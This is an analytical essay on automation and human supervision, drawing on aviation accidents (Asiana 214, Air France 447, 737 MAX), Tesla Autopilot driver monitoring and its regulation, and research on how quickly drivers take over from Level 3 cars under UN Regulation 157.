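On Asiana 214, the automation stopped doing one task, and the crew carried on as though it were still doing it. On Air France 447, the pilots knew at once that they had to fly the aircraft, but they didn't know why or what condition it was in. Bainbridge's plant operators could study the process before they took over, and later designs for automated cars give the driver at least a few seconds' notice. The Air France copilots had no time to study the situation and no notice, and the aircraft was already falling when the captain returned to the cockpit.

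A remedy for one of these failures could worsen the other. KQED reports that Asiana wanted an audible warning whenever the throttle changed to HOLD, a setting in which it no longer maintained speed. This might have saved Asiana 214, but HOLD is a normal part of many descents, so the warning could cause alarm fatigue. Another audible warning would have been of little use to the Air France crew, who already had several.

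The existing low-speed alert was designed for cruise, where a crew usually has height to spare. The NTSB suggested a more selective alert for landing, which might take account of speed, altitude and the time the engines need to respond. It would sound earlier when the aircraft was low and its engines were idle, but would not sound during normal uses of HOLD. Because it would warn of the danger directly, the crew would not need to understand the autothrottle.

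In both cockpits, the pilots were also unsure how they had divided the work among themselves. On Asiana 214, each pilot thought the other was responsible for abandoning the landing, possibly because the airline's policies were inconsistent about who had the authority to do so. On Air France 447, the copilot who was not flying announced that he was taking control, but the pilot flying took it back almost immediately without saying anything. Later, both moved their sidesticks at the same time. The A330's sidesticks are not mechanically linked, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing.

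### Design, training or pilot error

The companies involved disagreed about the causes of both accidents. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Asiana faults automatic throttles in doomed flight* (2014), Boeing said that the autothrottle had worked properly and that Asiana's pilots were solely to blame, while Asiana blamed both its pilots and the autothrottle. AIN (2014) adds that the airline considered the low-speed warnings inadequate.

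Boeing was right that the autothrottle behaved as designed, but that is a weak defence when an FAA test pilot did not understand the design and, as KQED reports, US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem before the crash. The case against the pilots is also strong. The correct speed was on the display in front of them, and checking it is a basic duty on any landing, whatever the autothrottle is doing. Bramble told ABC7 News that a working autothrottle would probably have added power about 20 seconds before impact, which might have prevented the accident. A pilot checking the speed at that point might also have prevented it.

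Training is part of the explanation. Asiana encouraged its pilots to use automation as much as possible, and they usually left the autopilot on until 1,000 feet. The NTSB thought that the pilot flying would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power if he had flown the 777 by hand more often in training. This fits Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without use, although the investigators could not test it on this pilot.

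BEA's list of causes for Air France 447 starts with the iced probes, but most of the items are things the crew did or failed to do. All three pilots had practised handling unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous training season. A message that the speeds disagreed would have added little to what the copilot had already said aloud. A message naming the procedure might have helped more, because the crew noticed the symptom but didn't connect it to the response.

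The victims' families argue that Airbus and Air France knew about the problem with the probes and had not trained pilots for such an emergency at high altitude. According to AVweb, the companies had recognised deficiencies in the probes and started to replace them two days before the crash. The European regulator had considered the icing problem and decided not to make replacement mandatory.

A French court acquitted Air France and Airbus in 2023, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody could prove these had caused the crash. In May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the decision and convicted both of involuntary manslaughter. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros. The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked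 the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Both companies blame pilot error, and dpa-AFX's *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026) reports that both plan to appeal.

The ruling is compatible with BEA's finding that the pilots made serious mistakes. BEA's investigations are not meant to assign blame, and a mistake can be both the last event before an accident and a predictable result of earlier decisions. But "solely" is hard to reconcile with the evidence that the speed readings became usable again while the aircraft could still have been saved. The court's argument is more convincing as a claim about what the companies should have foreseen than as a complete account of why the aircraft crashed.

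### What changed, and what is still in dispute

Much of the response has focused on pilots. Asiana added straight-in visual approaches to its training. The NTSB issued 27 recommendations, including more manual flying at Asiana and, as AeroSafety World's *Safety News* (2014) reports, better training in autothrottle modes for all 777 pilots. The BEA issued 41 recommendations on Air France 447, covering training, cockpit design and other subjects. According to *Flying* magazine, they called for a review of how the stall warning works at very low speeds.

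Airlines have also tried to make pilots read the annunciator more reliably. A 2022 document from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, recommends procedures such as "verbalize, verify, monitor", in which a pilot says what they are selecting, checks that it has taken effect and watches what the aircraft does. These routines take little effort and can catch a wrong selection early. They are weakest when the crew is busy, as on Asiana 214, where the pilots missed the most important of the callouts their airline already required.

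The NTSB also asked the FAA to review how the 777 controls its speed and use the results to develop guidance for manufacturers on making automation more intuitive.

Boeing did not tell 737 MAX pilots about one of the aircraft's automatic functions, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), and left it out of their manuals. MCAS could push the nose down while a pilot was flying by hand, and it relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor at a time. False readings activated it before two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had told airlines about MCAS after the first crash, so lack of knowledge about it cannot fully explain the second. The same faulty data also set off several other alerts that the crews had to deal with. Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Urges Changes in Aircraft Design Assessments* (2019) reports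 that the NTSB asked the FAA to make safety assessments consider how pilots respond to multiple alerts at once. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and limited how often it could activate, and the FAA required pilots to train for it in a simulator.

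## Driver assistance that the driver must watch: Tesla Autopilot

Car buyers, unlike airline pilots, need no training to use automation and can switch on automatic steering during their first drive home. Tesla has offered this feature, called Autosteer, since 2015. It helps steer within a marked lane and is part of Autopilot, which also matches the speed of the traffic. A more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also responds to traffic lights and makes turns.

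Both are Level 2 systems, so the driver must notice anything the car misses and correct it immediately. The car may give warnings, but it cannot warn about a lorry that its cameras have not detected. Unlike a refinery operator, the driver therefore has to detect hazards as well as respond to them.

### Why sustained watching is hard

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could usefully search for submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this with a blank clock face whose pointer moved one step a second. Twelve times each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer moved two steps at once, and the observer had to press a key. In his results, published in 1948, observers missed about one in six of these double steps in the first half hour of a two-hour watch, and about one in four after that.

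Later experiments found the same decline with many other displays, but psychologists disagree about its cause. One explanation is that the work is too dull to hold attention. In 2008, Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued instead that watching for rare signals is hard, stressful and uses up mental resources. If dullness is the cause, drivers might benefit from something extra to do. The MEDIATOR project, a European research programme on interfaces for automated cars, tested this idea with a trivia quiz in a simulator. Drivers given the quiz were no less tired than those without it, but it seemed to help them keep track of the situation.

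A road is more interesting to watch than Mackworth's clock, but the driver has to respond much less often. If an assistance system needs correcting once every 1,000 miles, a driver travelling at 60 mph will correct it about once every 17 hours. The clock would have given 400 signals in that time. If engineers make the system ten times as reliable, the driver waits about 170 hours between corrections and has even more reason to believe that looking at a phone is safe.

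Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, cite studies that suggest drivers do draw this conclusion. Drivers with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the vehicle ahead, spent up to three times as much effort on other activities. With highly automated driving, they looked at the road 30% to 70% less. Some people fell asleep on test tracks even though experimenters had warned them the system might fail.

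### How a car checks that the driver is watching

Tesla originally checked drivers' attention only through the steering wheel. A sensor measures the turning force on the wheel, so it cannot distinguish hands resting lightly on the wheel from no hands at all. A weight hung on the rim can also register as a driver's hands. In 2018, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered the seller of one such weight, the Autopilot Buddy, to stop selling it. Other manufacturers use touch sensors, which can detect a light grip, but a driver can still hold the wheel while reading a message.

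In 2021, Tesla began to use a camera inside the car as well. Such cameras estimate where the driver's head and eyes are pointing, which is a much more direct measure of attention. Sunglasses or poor light can interfere with them, and they cannot detect whether the driver is thinking about the road. People can miss a signal even while looking at it, as Mackworth's observers did when they watched the clock.

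If the driver seems inattentive, the car shows a message, then adds sounds, and finally locks the driver out of the system temporarily. This escalation gives a distracted driver several chances to respond, but drivers also learn from it how long they can look away without consequences. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, observed this learning in a 2024 study of 14 people who drove with Autopilot for a month. They received nearly 3,900 attention reminders in about 12,000 miles. For about half of the reminders, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it hard enough. After the first week, the drivers let far fewer reminders escalate because they had learned to nudge the wheel in time. Lockout penalizes only drivers who ignore warnings, so it does not affect those who respond promptly and then look away again.

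In MEDIATOR's tests, drivers using assisted driving were less distracted when the interface included distraction warnings. The warnings and suggested mode changes somewhat reduced fatigue from monotony, but not sleepiness.

### The crashes and the recall

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB found that he had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and that the car had detected force on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. It blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for relying too much on the automation. It also found that the design had allowed him to disengage from driving for long periods, and that steering force was a poor way to measure attention.

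In March 2018, a Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane near Mountain View, California, and hit a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, killing its driver. A game had been active on his phone, and the car detected no hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash.

In 2017, the NTSB had asked manufacturers to find better ways to monitor drivers and to prevent Level 2 systems from working on roads they were not designed for. The highway at Williston, for example, had crossing traffic, which Autopilot was not built to handle. Tesla replied in a later investigation that such restrictions do not apply to Level 2, because the driver decides where the system is suitable. This is consistent with the definition of Level 2, but drivers often cannot make that decision well. Tesla knows which situations its software handles badly, while drivers usually have to find out by using it.

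NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot in August 2021. It reviewed 956 crashes and found three recurring types among 467 of them. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. In 145, the car left the road where its tyres had poor grip. In the other 111, it left the road after the driver had accidentally turned off Autosteer. At least 13 of the crashes NHTSA reviewed were fatal and apparently involved foreseeable misuse. The agency concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers were too weak for a system that could be used in so many places.

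These counts identify ways the arrangement fails, but they do not show whether people crash more often with Autopilot than without it. Tesla argues that its systems make driving safer. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) notes that Tesla's German page calls FSD seven times safer than human drivers, based on an estimated US average. That average covers older cars and different roads, and Tesla gives the software credit for crashes that the supervising driver prevented.

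In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States. It did not accept NHTSA's analysis but agreed to update the software. The update made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from motorways, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked, because updated cars had continued to crash. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it, so the people most likely to misuse Autopilot could avoid one of the measures meant to stop them. The second investigation was still open in 2025.

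A separate NHTSA investigation of FSD reached a more advanced stage in March 2026. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that the investigation now covers about 3.2 million cars and that this stage typically precedes a possible recall.

### What the name tells the driver

IIHS surveyed more than 2,000 drivers in 2019 about the names of five Level 2 systems, without telling them which company made each one. Forty-eight per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with a third or fewer for each of the other names. Most of the respondents had never used the system, so the survey measures what the name suggests to the public.

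A later IIHS study, from 2022, surveyed about 600 regular users. The share who said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving was 42% for Autopilot, 53% for General Motors' Super Cruise and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise had a higher figure than Autopilot despite its less suggestive name, probably in part because letting drivers take their hands off the wheel leads them to think the system can do more.

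California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) acted against the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" as false advertising, and announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that it had adopted a judge's finding that they were misleading. Tesla's website had also said that the system could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), the judge said the naming followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

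The DMV gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days. Tesla complied, and in February 2026 the DMV withdrew the threat. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Dagens' *Tesla drops Autopilot branding after public pressure pushes it back* reports that since January Tesla has also left Autosteer out of all new Model 3 and Model Y cars, a change the DMV had not required. Cars sold earlier still have Autosteer.

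Tesla also sued to reverse the decision. In its court filing, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026), Tesla says that nobody could buy or use either feature without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that the car was not autonomous. Creative Bloq's *Tesla insists it isn't guilty of false advertising* reports that Tesla considers the ruling unconstitutional and that the DMV will defend it.

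Tesla is right that its warnings were explicit, and aircraft autopilots need supervision too. But drivers see the name "Autopilot" every day, whereas they read a warning once, often just to get past it. The survey of users suggests that many owners who must have seen such warnings were still comfortable treating the car as self-driving.

Tesla has given up the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe. In September 2026, it offered to call the system "Tesla Assisted Driving". On 6 October, Germany's transport ministry published a statement calling the old name misleading because the driver must pay attention at all times and remains fully responsible. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that the new name has appeared on Tesla's European websites, while the American site still uses the old one.

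Lambert found that little else had changed. The German page still promises that the car will drive its owner "almost anywhere" under active supervision, and it ends with a section on the autonomous future. He reports that the version approved in the Netherlands can exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%, and that Germany wants to reduce this to 10%. At either setting, the car can break the speed limit while the driver remains responsible.

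### What drivers understand about modes

Even a driver who knows the system needs supervision can be wrong about what it is doing. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, surveyed 838 drivers online, mainly in the United States and Britain. The drivers imagined they had just braked, steered or accelerated while using a Level 2 system, then said who would mainly control the speed, the distance to the car ahead and the steering. The researchers compared the answers with the owner's manuals of cars from nine brands.

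| What the driver did | Driver now controls speed | Driver now controls distance | Driver now steers | What the nine cars did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braked | 87% | 85% | 77% | All stopped controlling speed and distance |
| Steered | 46% | 47% | 94% | All kept controlling speed and distance; five stopped steering |
| Accelerated | 86% | 73% | 44% | About half kept controlling speed and distance |

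About half the respondents expected to control the speed themselves after steering, although none of the nine cars worked that way. Few chose "I don't know", so those who were wrong probably didn't realize it. About one in eight made the more dangerous mistake of thinking the car would still control the speed after they had braked, when it would have stopped doing so. The crew of Asiana 214 made the same mistake about their autothrottle.

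Some of the answers may be less wrong than they look. In many cars the system only helps with the steering, so a respondent could reasonably say that the driver is mainly steering even when it is on. Tesla's Autosteer, however, fully controls the steering until the driver overrides it, and then switches off completely. This creates a problem for the steering check described above. A driver answers an attention reminder by turning the wheel slightly, but turning it a little harder switches off Autosteer, while the cruise control may stay on. The 111 crashes in NHTSA's third group show that accidental disengagement is a real danger, but the figure does not show how many began with a reminder.

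More than 99% of the respondents said they would keep their hands on the wheel in a Level 2 car after each of these actions. People who know this rule may not follow it, as the IIHS study of reminders showed. The respondents expected a Level 3 car to do more. Only 52% thought they would have to steer after braking, compared with 77% for a Level 2 car.

Researchers have also found mode confusion on real roads. In *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (2025), van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues review three studies of the Tesla Model S for TNO, a Dutch research organisation. In one, Mica Endsley recorded her own experiences over six months, and mode confusion was her most frequent problem. The lever for the cruise control and Autosteer was just below the turn signal, so the car sometimes sped up when she meant to change lanes. In another, drivers believed the car was steering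 when it was only controlling the speed, or doing neither. They often learned of the mistake from the researchers or the car's movements rather than from the display. None of the confusion in the three studies led to a dangerous situation.

The TNO report names three causes of mode confusion: misreading what the system is doing, not knowing how it works, and not understanding what its limits mean for safety. To look for these causes before an accident occurs, the researchers drew each exchange between car and driver as a sequence of steps. At each step they asked whether one side could miss or misinterpret the other's signal.

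They then tested a BMW that offered assisted driving, hands-free assisted driving, and a Level 3 mode called Personal Pilot. They had studied the manual but were wrong about how the car would switch to the hands-free mode. The display showed that the mode was ready, and the car activated it only when the driver let go of the wheel. Since specialists who had studied the manual made this mistake, an ordinary owner is unlikely to do better.

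In another test, Personal Pilot had just started in slow traffic when the cars ahead sped up, and the system asked the driver to take over. He pressed the accelerator to the floor, but the car did not respond because his hands were only touching the wheel. In that mode, the accelerator does not work unless the driver is gripping the wheel. This complies with the UN rules for such systems, and a car should not surge forward because someone's foot slipped. But the driver had done what the situation seemed to require, and the researchers suggest that an audible prompt to hold the wheel would have cleared up the confusion.

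Dashboard symbols often fail to prevent these misunderstandings. Carsten and Martens found that in a Volvo S90 and a Mercedes E-Class, a green steering wheel symbol turned grey when the steering assistance was on but not working properly. A driver who is watching the road, as the rules require, will probably miss such a small change. Some cars also made a sound, but only if the driver was not holding the wheel. Tesla's much more detailed display showed the lane markings and surrounding vehicles the car had detected. Carsten and Martens argue that this display is better at building trust than at preparing drivers to intervene, because drivers have to look away from the road to work out what is missing from the picture.

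### Showing reliability or stating the task

Designers can improve these displays by showing how well the automation is performing and letting drivers infer what they need to do, or by stating the task directly, for example "Watch the road".

Tinga and colleagues compared the two in *Human machine interface design for continuous support of mode awareness* (2022). Participants took simulated drives in an online session with an experimenter and thought aloud. The reliability display was easier to understand and use, especially when it also showed how long the current mode would last, what would come next and why. The MEDIATOR project likewise found that drivers preferred information about the automation's status to information about their own task.

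There is also evidence that displays should state the driver's task. *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems* (Czupi and Shi, 2025) reports that, in the same study, the task display gave people a clearer idea of which activities they were allowed to do. Czupi and Shi, at Germany's Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute, also tested this kind of wording themselves. They showed videos of displays for seven systems to 37 of the institute's employees, none from its automotive engineering division. Eighteen people saw names in the style of current marketing, such as "Ultimate Pilot". The other 19 saw descriptive names, such as "Assisted Mode", and for most systems a short reminder of their role, such as "Please supervise and correct".

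| Share of correct answers | Marketing names | Descriptive names and reminders |
|---|---|---|
| The person's role | 50% | 73% |
| Who does which part of the driving | 53% | 68% |
| Which other activities are allowed | 44% | 53% (difference not significant) |

The improvement was especially clear for the hands-free Level 2 system, where people most easily assume the car is doing everything. But the names and the reminders changed together, so the test cannot separate their effects. More than half of the second group said they had relied on the reminders when answering, so the test partly measured whether people could repeat what they had just read. The last row concerns the knowledge that matters most in practice, because a driver who knows that the role is to "supervise" may still think watching a film is acceptable.

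These studies cover several modes, and the driver's task changes between them. In a car that offers only Level 2, the task is always to watch the road, so drivers soon stop noticing a permanent message. Reliability does vary, but a display that shows it as high could encourage the driver to relax, and the car may rate its reliability as high because it has failed to detect something. For Level 2, the evidence therefore supports using both methods selectively. The car could state the driver's task when the system starts and when the driver looks away, and give a conspicuous signal when it loses the lane markings. It should not suggest that the driver can stop watching because there are no problems.

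MEDIATOR recommends a similar combination. Its test cars used amber lighting for assisted driving and purple for more automated driving. The project advises adding explicit instructions for inexperienced drivers and using the same colours across all manufacturers, since a driver who changes cars could otherwise learn the wrong meaning.

### What regulations and ratings require

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems in Europe and other countries that apply it. The car must monitor the driver's hands and where the driver is looking. If the driver lets go of the wheel or looks away for about five seconds, the car must ask the driver to hold the wheel or watch the road again, and it must make the request more urgent if the driver does not respond. If the driver still does nothing, the car must stop itself. A driver who is repeatedly inattentive cannot use the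 system again until the car is restarted. Later amendments allow hands-free driving on motorways under further conditions.

The regulation handles long distractions better than short ones. At 70 mph, a car travels more than 150 metres in five seconds. The driver at Mountain View had his hands off the wheel for the last six seconds, so a request after five seconds would have given him about one second to react.

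In April 2026, Dutch regulators approved a more restrictive version of FSD than the American one. According to Claims Journal, they said a car with the system "is not self-driving". Tesla is still seeking approval in other European countries.

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, has graded assisted driving since 2020. A car's score for assistance counts only up to its score for keeping the driver engaged, so a manufacturer cannot make up for weak driver monitoring with better steering. In 2020, the Tesla Model 3 scored 87 for assistance but only 36 for engagement. Since 2026, Euro NCAP's main star rating has also given more credit to systems that track the driver's eyes and head.

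IIHS published its first ratings of these safeguards in March 2024. To earn a good rating, a system must monitor both gaze and hands, escalate its alerts quickly, slow the car if the driver does not respond, and then lock the driver out for the rest of the trip. It must also not work if the driver's seat belt is undone. Of the 14 systems rated, one was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor, including Autopilot and FSD. IIHS tested Tesla's software from before the recall, so the ratings do not show how much the update improved it.

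## Cars that hand driving back: takeover requests

When a Level 3 car reaches the limit of what it can handle, it has to get the driver, who may be reading or watching a film, to start driving again. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which the company launched in Germany and brought to the United States in 2023, was one of the first systems on sale to do this.

Thubron's *Mercedes-Benz becomes first automaker to sell Level 3 autonomous vehicles* describes the American version of Mercedes's Level 3 system. It worked on approved motorways in California and Nevada, in heavy traffic, by day and in clear weather, at less than 40 mph. Drivers could play games on the central display but could not sleep, and a camera checked that they were ready to respond. Mercedes later raised the maximum speed in Germany to 95 km/h, but Carscoops reports that the US maximum stayed at 60 km/h.

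The car had backup steering, brakes and power, and duplicates of some sensors, according to Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*. It could therefore keep driving after a single failure while it waited for the driver to take over.

### One handover, second by second

The rules come from *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on roads with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

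Suppose Drive Pilot is driving at 95 km/h while the driver watches a film on the central display, and the route leaves the motorway at the next exit. The exit is a planned event because it is known in advance. The car must send the takeover request (a "transition demand" in the regulation) early enough that it could still stop before the exit if the driver did not respond. Roadworks, bad weather and missing lane markings are unplanned events. The car must send the request as soon as it detects one of these or a fault in the system.

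| Time after the request | Distance covered at 95 km/h | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 m | The car shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel, adds a sound or vibration, and stops the film |
| 4 seconds at the latest | 106 m | The warning becomes more urgent and includes a signal the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | 264 m | If the driver has not taken over, the car begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre |
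| About 17 seconds at the earliest | 351 m | The car comes to a stop |

The last row assumes that the car keeps its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, normally the hardest braking the regulation allows in this manoeuvre. The car would then have to make the request at least 350 metres before the exit. It may slow down while it waits, but it may not stop unless the situation requires it. After a severe failure, it can begin the manoeuvre at once.

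A minimal-risk manoeuvre ends with the car stopped in the safest place it can reach, with its hazard lights on. A car stopped in a motorway lane endangers the traffic behind it, so any system that works above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. Drive Pilot also makes an emergency call and unlocks the doors, in case the driver is ill. The driver cannot switch the system on again until they restart the car.

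The driver can take over before that by pressing the button that switches the system off, or by steering, braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Once a request is under way, the driver only has to take hold of the wheel, provided the car confirms that they are attentive. The car counts the driver as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, are looking at the mirrors, or have turned their head towards the driving task. Pressing a pedal without holding the wheel only triggers a request, the rule that confused the BMW test driver described earlier.

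After the handover, the car is not allowed to switch to adaptive cruise control or any other continuous assistance. The driver does all the driving, so cannot make the mistake of the Asiana 214 crew, who thought one part of the automation was still working. Emergency braking stays available, and the car is allowed to reduce its steering assistance gradually.

The regulation also covers drivers who can no longer respond. The car must check for signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, and must treat the driver as unavailable if it hasn't detected at least two kinds of sign in the last 30 seconds. It then gives a warning and, within 15 seconds, a takeover request. With the ten-second wait that follows, a driver who fell asleep could travel for up to 55 seconds, or about 1.5 kilometres at 95 km/h, before the car began to stop. A camera that detects closed eyes could shorten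 this considerably, but the regulation doesn't require one.

### Why the car must handle emergencies itself

The car's sensors can't detect obstacles ten seconds ahead. A system with a top speed of 95 km/h need only detect obstacles up to a little over 80 metres away, a distance the car covers in about three seconds. If a lorry drops its load just inside that range, no driver can put down a phone, understand the scene and respond in time.

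The United Nations regulation requires the car to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane without the driver's help, and to brake as hard as necessary when a collision is imminent. The takeover request comes afterwards, when the car has dealt with the danger but cannot continue. This agrees with Bainbridge's argument that the response to a failure that unfolds in seconds has to be automatic. In many takeover experiments, however, the car will crash within a few seconds if the driver does nothing, so the results describe a harder task than the one the regulation gives drivers.

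### How long drivers take

Christian Gold and colleagues published one of the most influential of these experiments in 2013. Drivers in a simulator were busy with another task at 120 km/h when they received a request to take over, either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that drivers took over after 2.10 seconds on average with five seconds' warning and 2.89 seconds with seven. Drivers with the longer warning therefore used about 0.8 of their two extra seconds before acting, which left them about 1.2 seconds more to complete the manoeuvre. Drivers with five seconds decided faster but generally responded less well, and even those with seven had low situation awareness. Seven seconds has nonetheless become a common warning time in later experiments.

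In a 2017 experiment, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 people drive a simulator at 70 mph and resume control at their own pace when asked, with no danger ahead. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The median was about four and a half seconds when they had been watching the road and about six when they had been reading. Drivers evidently take much longer when they can choose their own pace than when they are about to crash.

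The largest synthesis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

To find out what causes the differences, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment.

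| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Looking at something without holding it | +0.29 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | +1.19 s |
| Driver could anticipate the request (few studies) | −0.54 s |
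| Other traffic present (few studies) | +0.49 s |

The first row shows that drivers partly choose how quickly to take over. Across studies, they took an average of 3.95 seconds in situations of low urgency and 2.25 seconds in urgent ones. A driver who takes four seconds when there is plenty of time might have managed two in an emergency, so takeover time reflects both how fast people can respond and how fast they think they need to. About 60% of the averages that the researchers could classify came from urgent situations. The overall average of 2.72 seconds therefore mostly describes emergencies, while requests from a system like Drive Pilot are usually less urgent.

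The rows on devices point to a gap in the regulation, which requires the car to stop a film on its own screen but doesn't prevent a driver from finishing a message on a handheld phone. The driver also has to put the phone down before taking the wheel, and holding a device added over four times as much delay as looking at something hands-free.

Practice also matters more on the road than in a laboratory. A study participant may take over several times in an hour, but the owner of a Level 3 car might go weeks without a difficult request, so each one is more like a first takeover than a second. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

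### Why the mean misleads

Each of the 520 takeover times in the meta-analysis is an average, so the slowest person in most of the experiments took longer than the meta-analysis shows. Takeover times are usually skewed to the right because nobody can respond instantly, but some people take many times longer than others. Conditions that raise the average also tend to increase the spread. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean takeover time and the standard deviation.

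Suppose, as an invented example, that takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. The median is 3 seconds, and the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.5. The mean is then 3.4 seconds, and a time budget of that length would be too short for 40% of drivers. The last column repeats the calculation for a median of 4.5 seconds, which is close to the median for drivers who resumed control at their own pace.

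| Time budget | Distance at 95 km/h | Drivers who need longer (median 3 s) | Drivers who need longer (median 4.5 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 132 m | 15% | 42% |
| 7 seconds | 185 m | 4.5% | 19% |
| 10 seconds | 264 m | 0.8% | 5.5% |

In the first case, a budget of seven seconds is twice the mean response time, yet about one driver in 22 would miss it. If people respond as they did in the self-paced experiment, one in 18 would be too slow even with ten seconds. The share of drivers who are too slow also depends heavily on the spread of response times, which designers know less well than the average.

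In an experiment with an obstacle, a driver who misses the time budget crashes. Under the UN regulation, the car instead starts to slow down, and the driver can still take over while it does so. A late driver is therefore much less dangerous than the table alone suggests, but a manufacturer with many cars on the road can expect a steady number of them to stop on motorways.

### Holding the wheel and understanding the road

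Researchers commonly count a takeover as complete when the driver turns the steering wheel more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. A startled person can do either without knowing what is in the next lane. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time people needed to get their hands and feet ready barely varied between situations. They suggest that this movement is more like a reflex, which would make it a poor measure of how well the driver understands the situation.

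Drivers take longer to understand the situation around them than to switch off the automation. In a simulator study by the German insurers' accident research unit, Tobias Vogelpohl and colleagues found that about 90% of distracted drivers had switched off the automation after seven or eight seconds, but it took 12 to 15 seconds before the same share had looked at the mirror and the speed display. Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds reported in 2014 that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after control returned to them, during which a car travelling at 95 km/h covers about a kilometre.

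Unsteady steering is not necessarily dangerous, and on an empty, straight road a driver may have no reason to check the mirrors at once. But if the road narrows just after the handover, the driver needs to know about the cars alongside. The regulation's test for attention requires hands on the wheel and one sign that the driver is looking in the right direction. A driver can pass it before knowing about those cars, because it shows only that the driver has started to build a picture of the road. A stricter test might require a look at both the road and a mirror, but it would also lead to more minimal-risk manoeuvres for drivers who were ready.

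The car's data store must also log each takeover request, the reason for it and how the driver switched the system off, with times accurate to within one second. The regulation does not require it to record where the driver was looking, so the log can establish who was driving but gives little evidence of how much that person understood.

### The takeover buffer

Liang and colleagues divide the time budget into the time the driver needs to take over and a takeover buffer, the time left after that before the car reaches its limit:

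takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time

A researcher can calculate the buffer after each trial, but a designer has to choose it beforehand and add it to the driver's predicted takeover time. The buffer gives the driver time to look around and finish the manoeuvre, and it allows for errors in the prediction. Liang and colleagues calculate averages from ten studies that recommended a budget. The average takeover time, which ends at the driver's first action, is 2.65 seconds, and the average buffer after it is more than twice as long, at 6.00 seconds.

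The average buffer is less reliable than it looks, because in eight of the ten studies the recommended buffer was the longest one tested or the only one. Gold's group tested five and seven seconds and recommended at least seven, and another group tested up to 15 seconds and recommended 15. Such results show that the shorter buffers were worse, but not when extra time stops helping. An experiment that directly compared buffers of three to six seconds found that four seconds was the shortest that met its target for collisions.

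Even the advantage of longer time budgets is not firmly established. Weaver and DeLucia's 2022 meta-analysis of 51 experiments on the quality of takeovers, as opposed to their speed, found only weak evidence that shorter budgets made performance worse. The effect of other activities was clearer, especially activities that competed with driving for the same resources, such as the driver's eyes.

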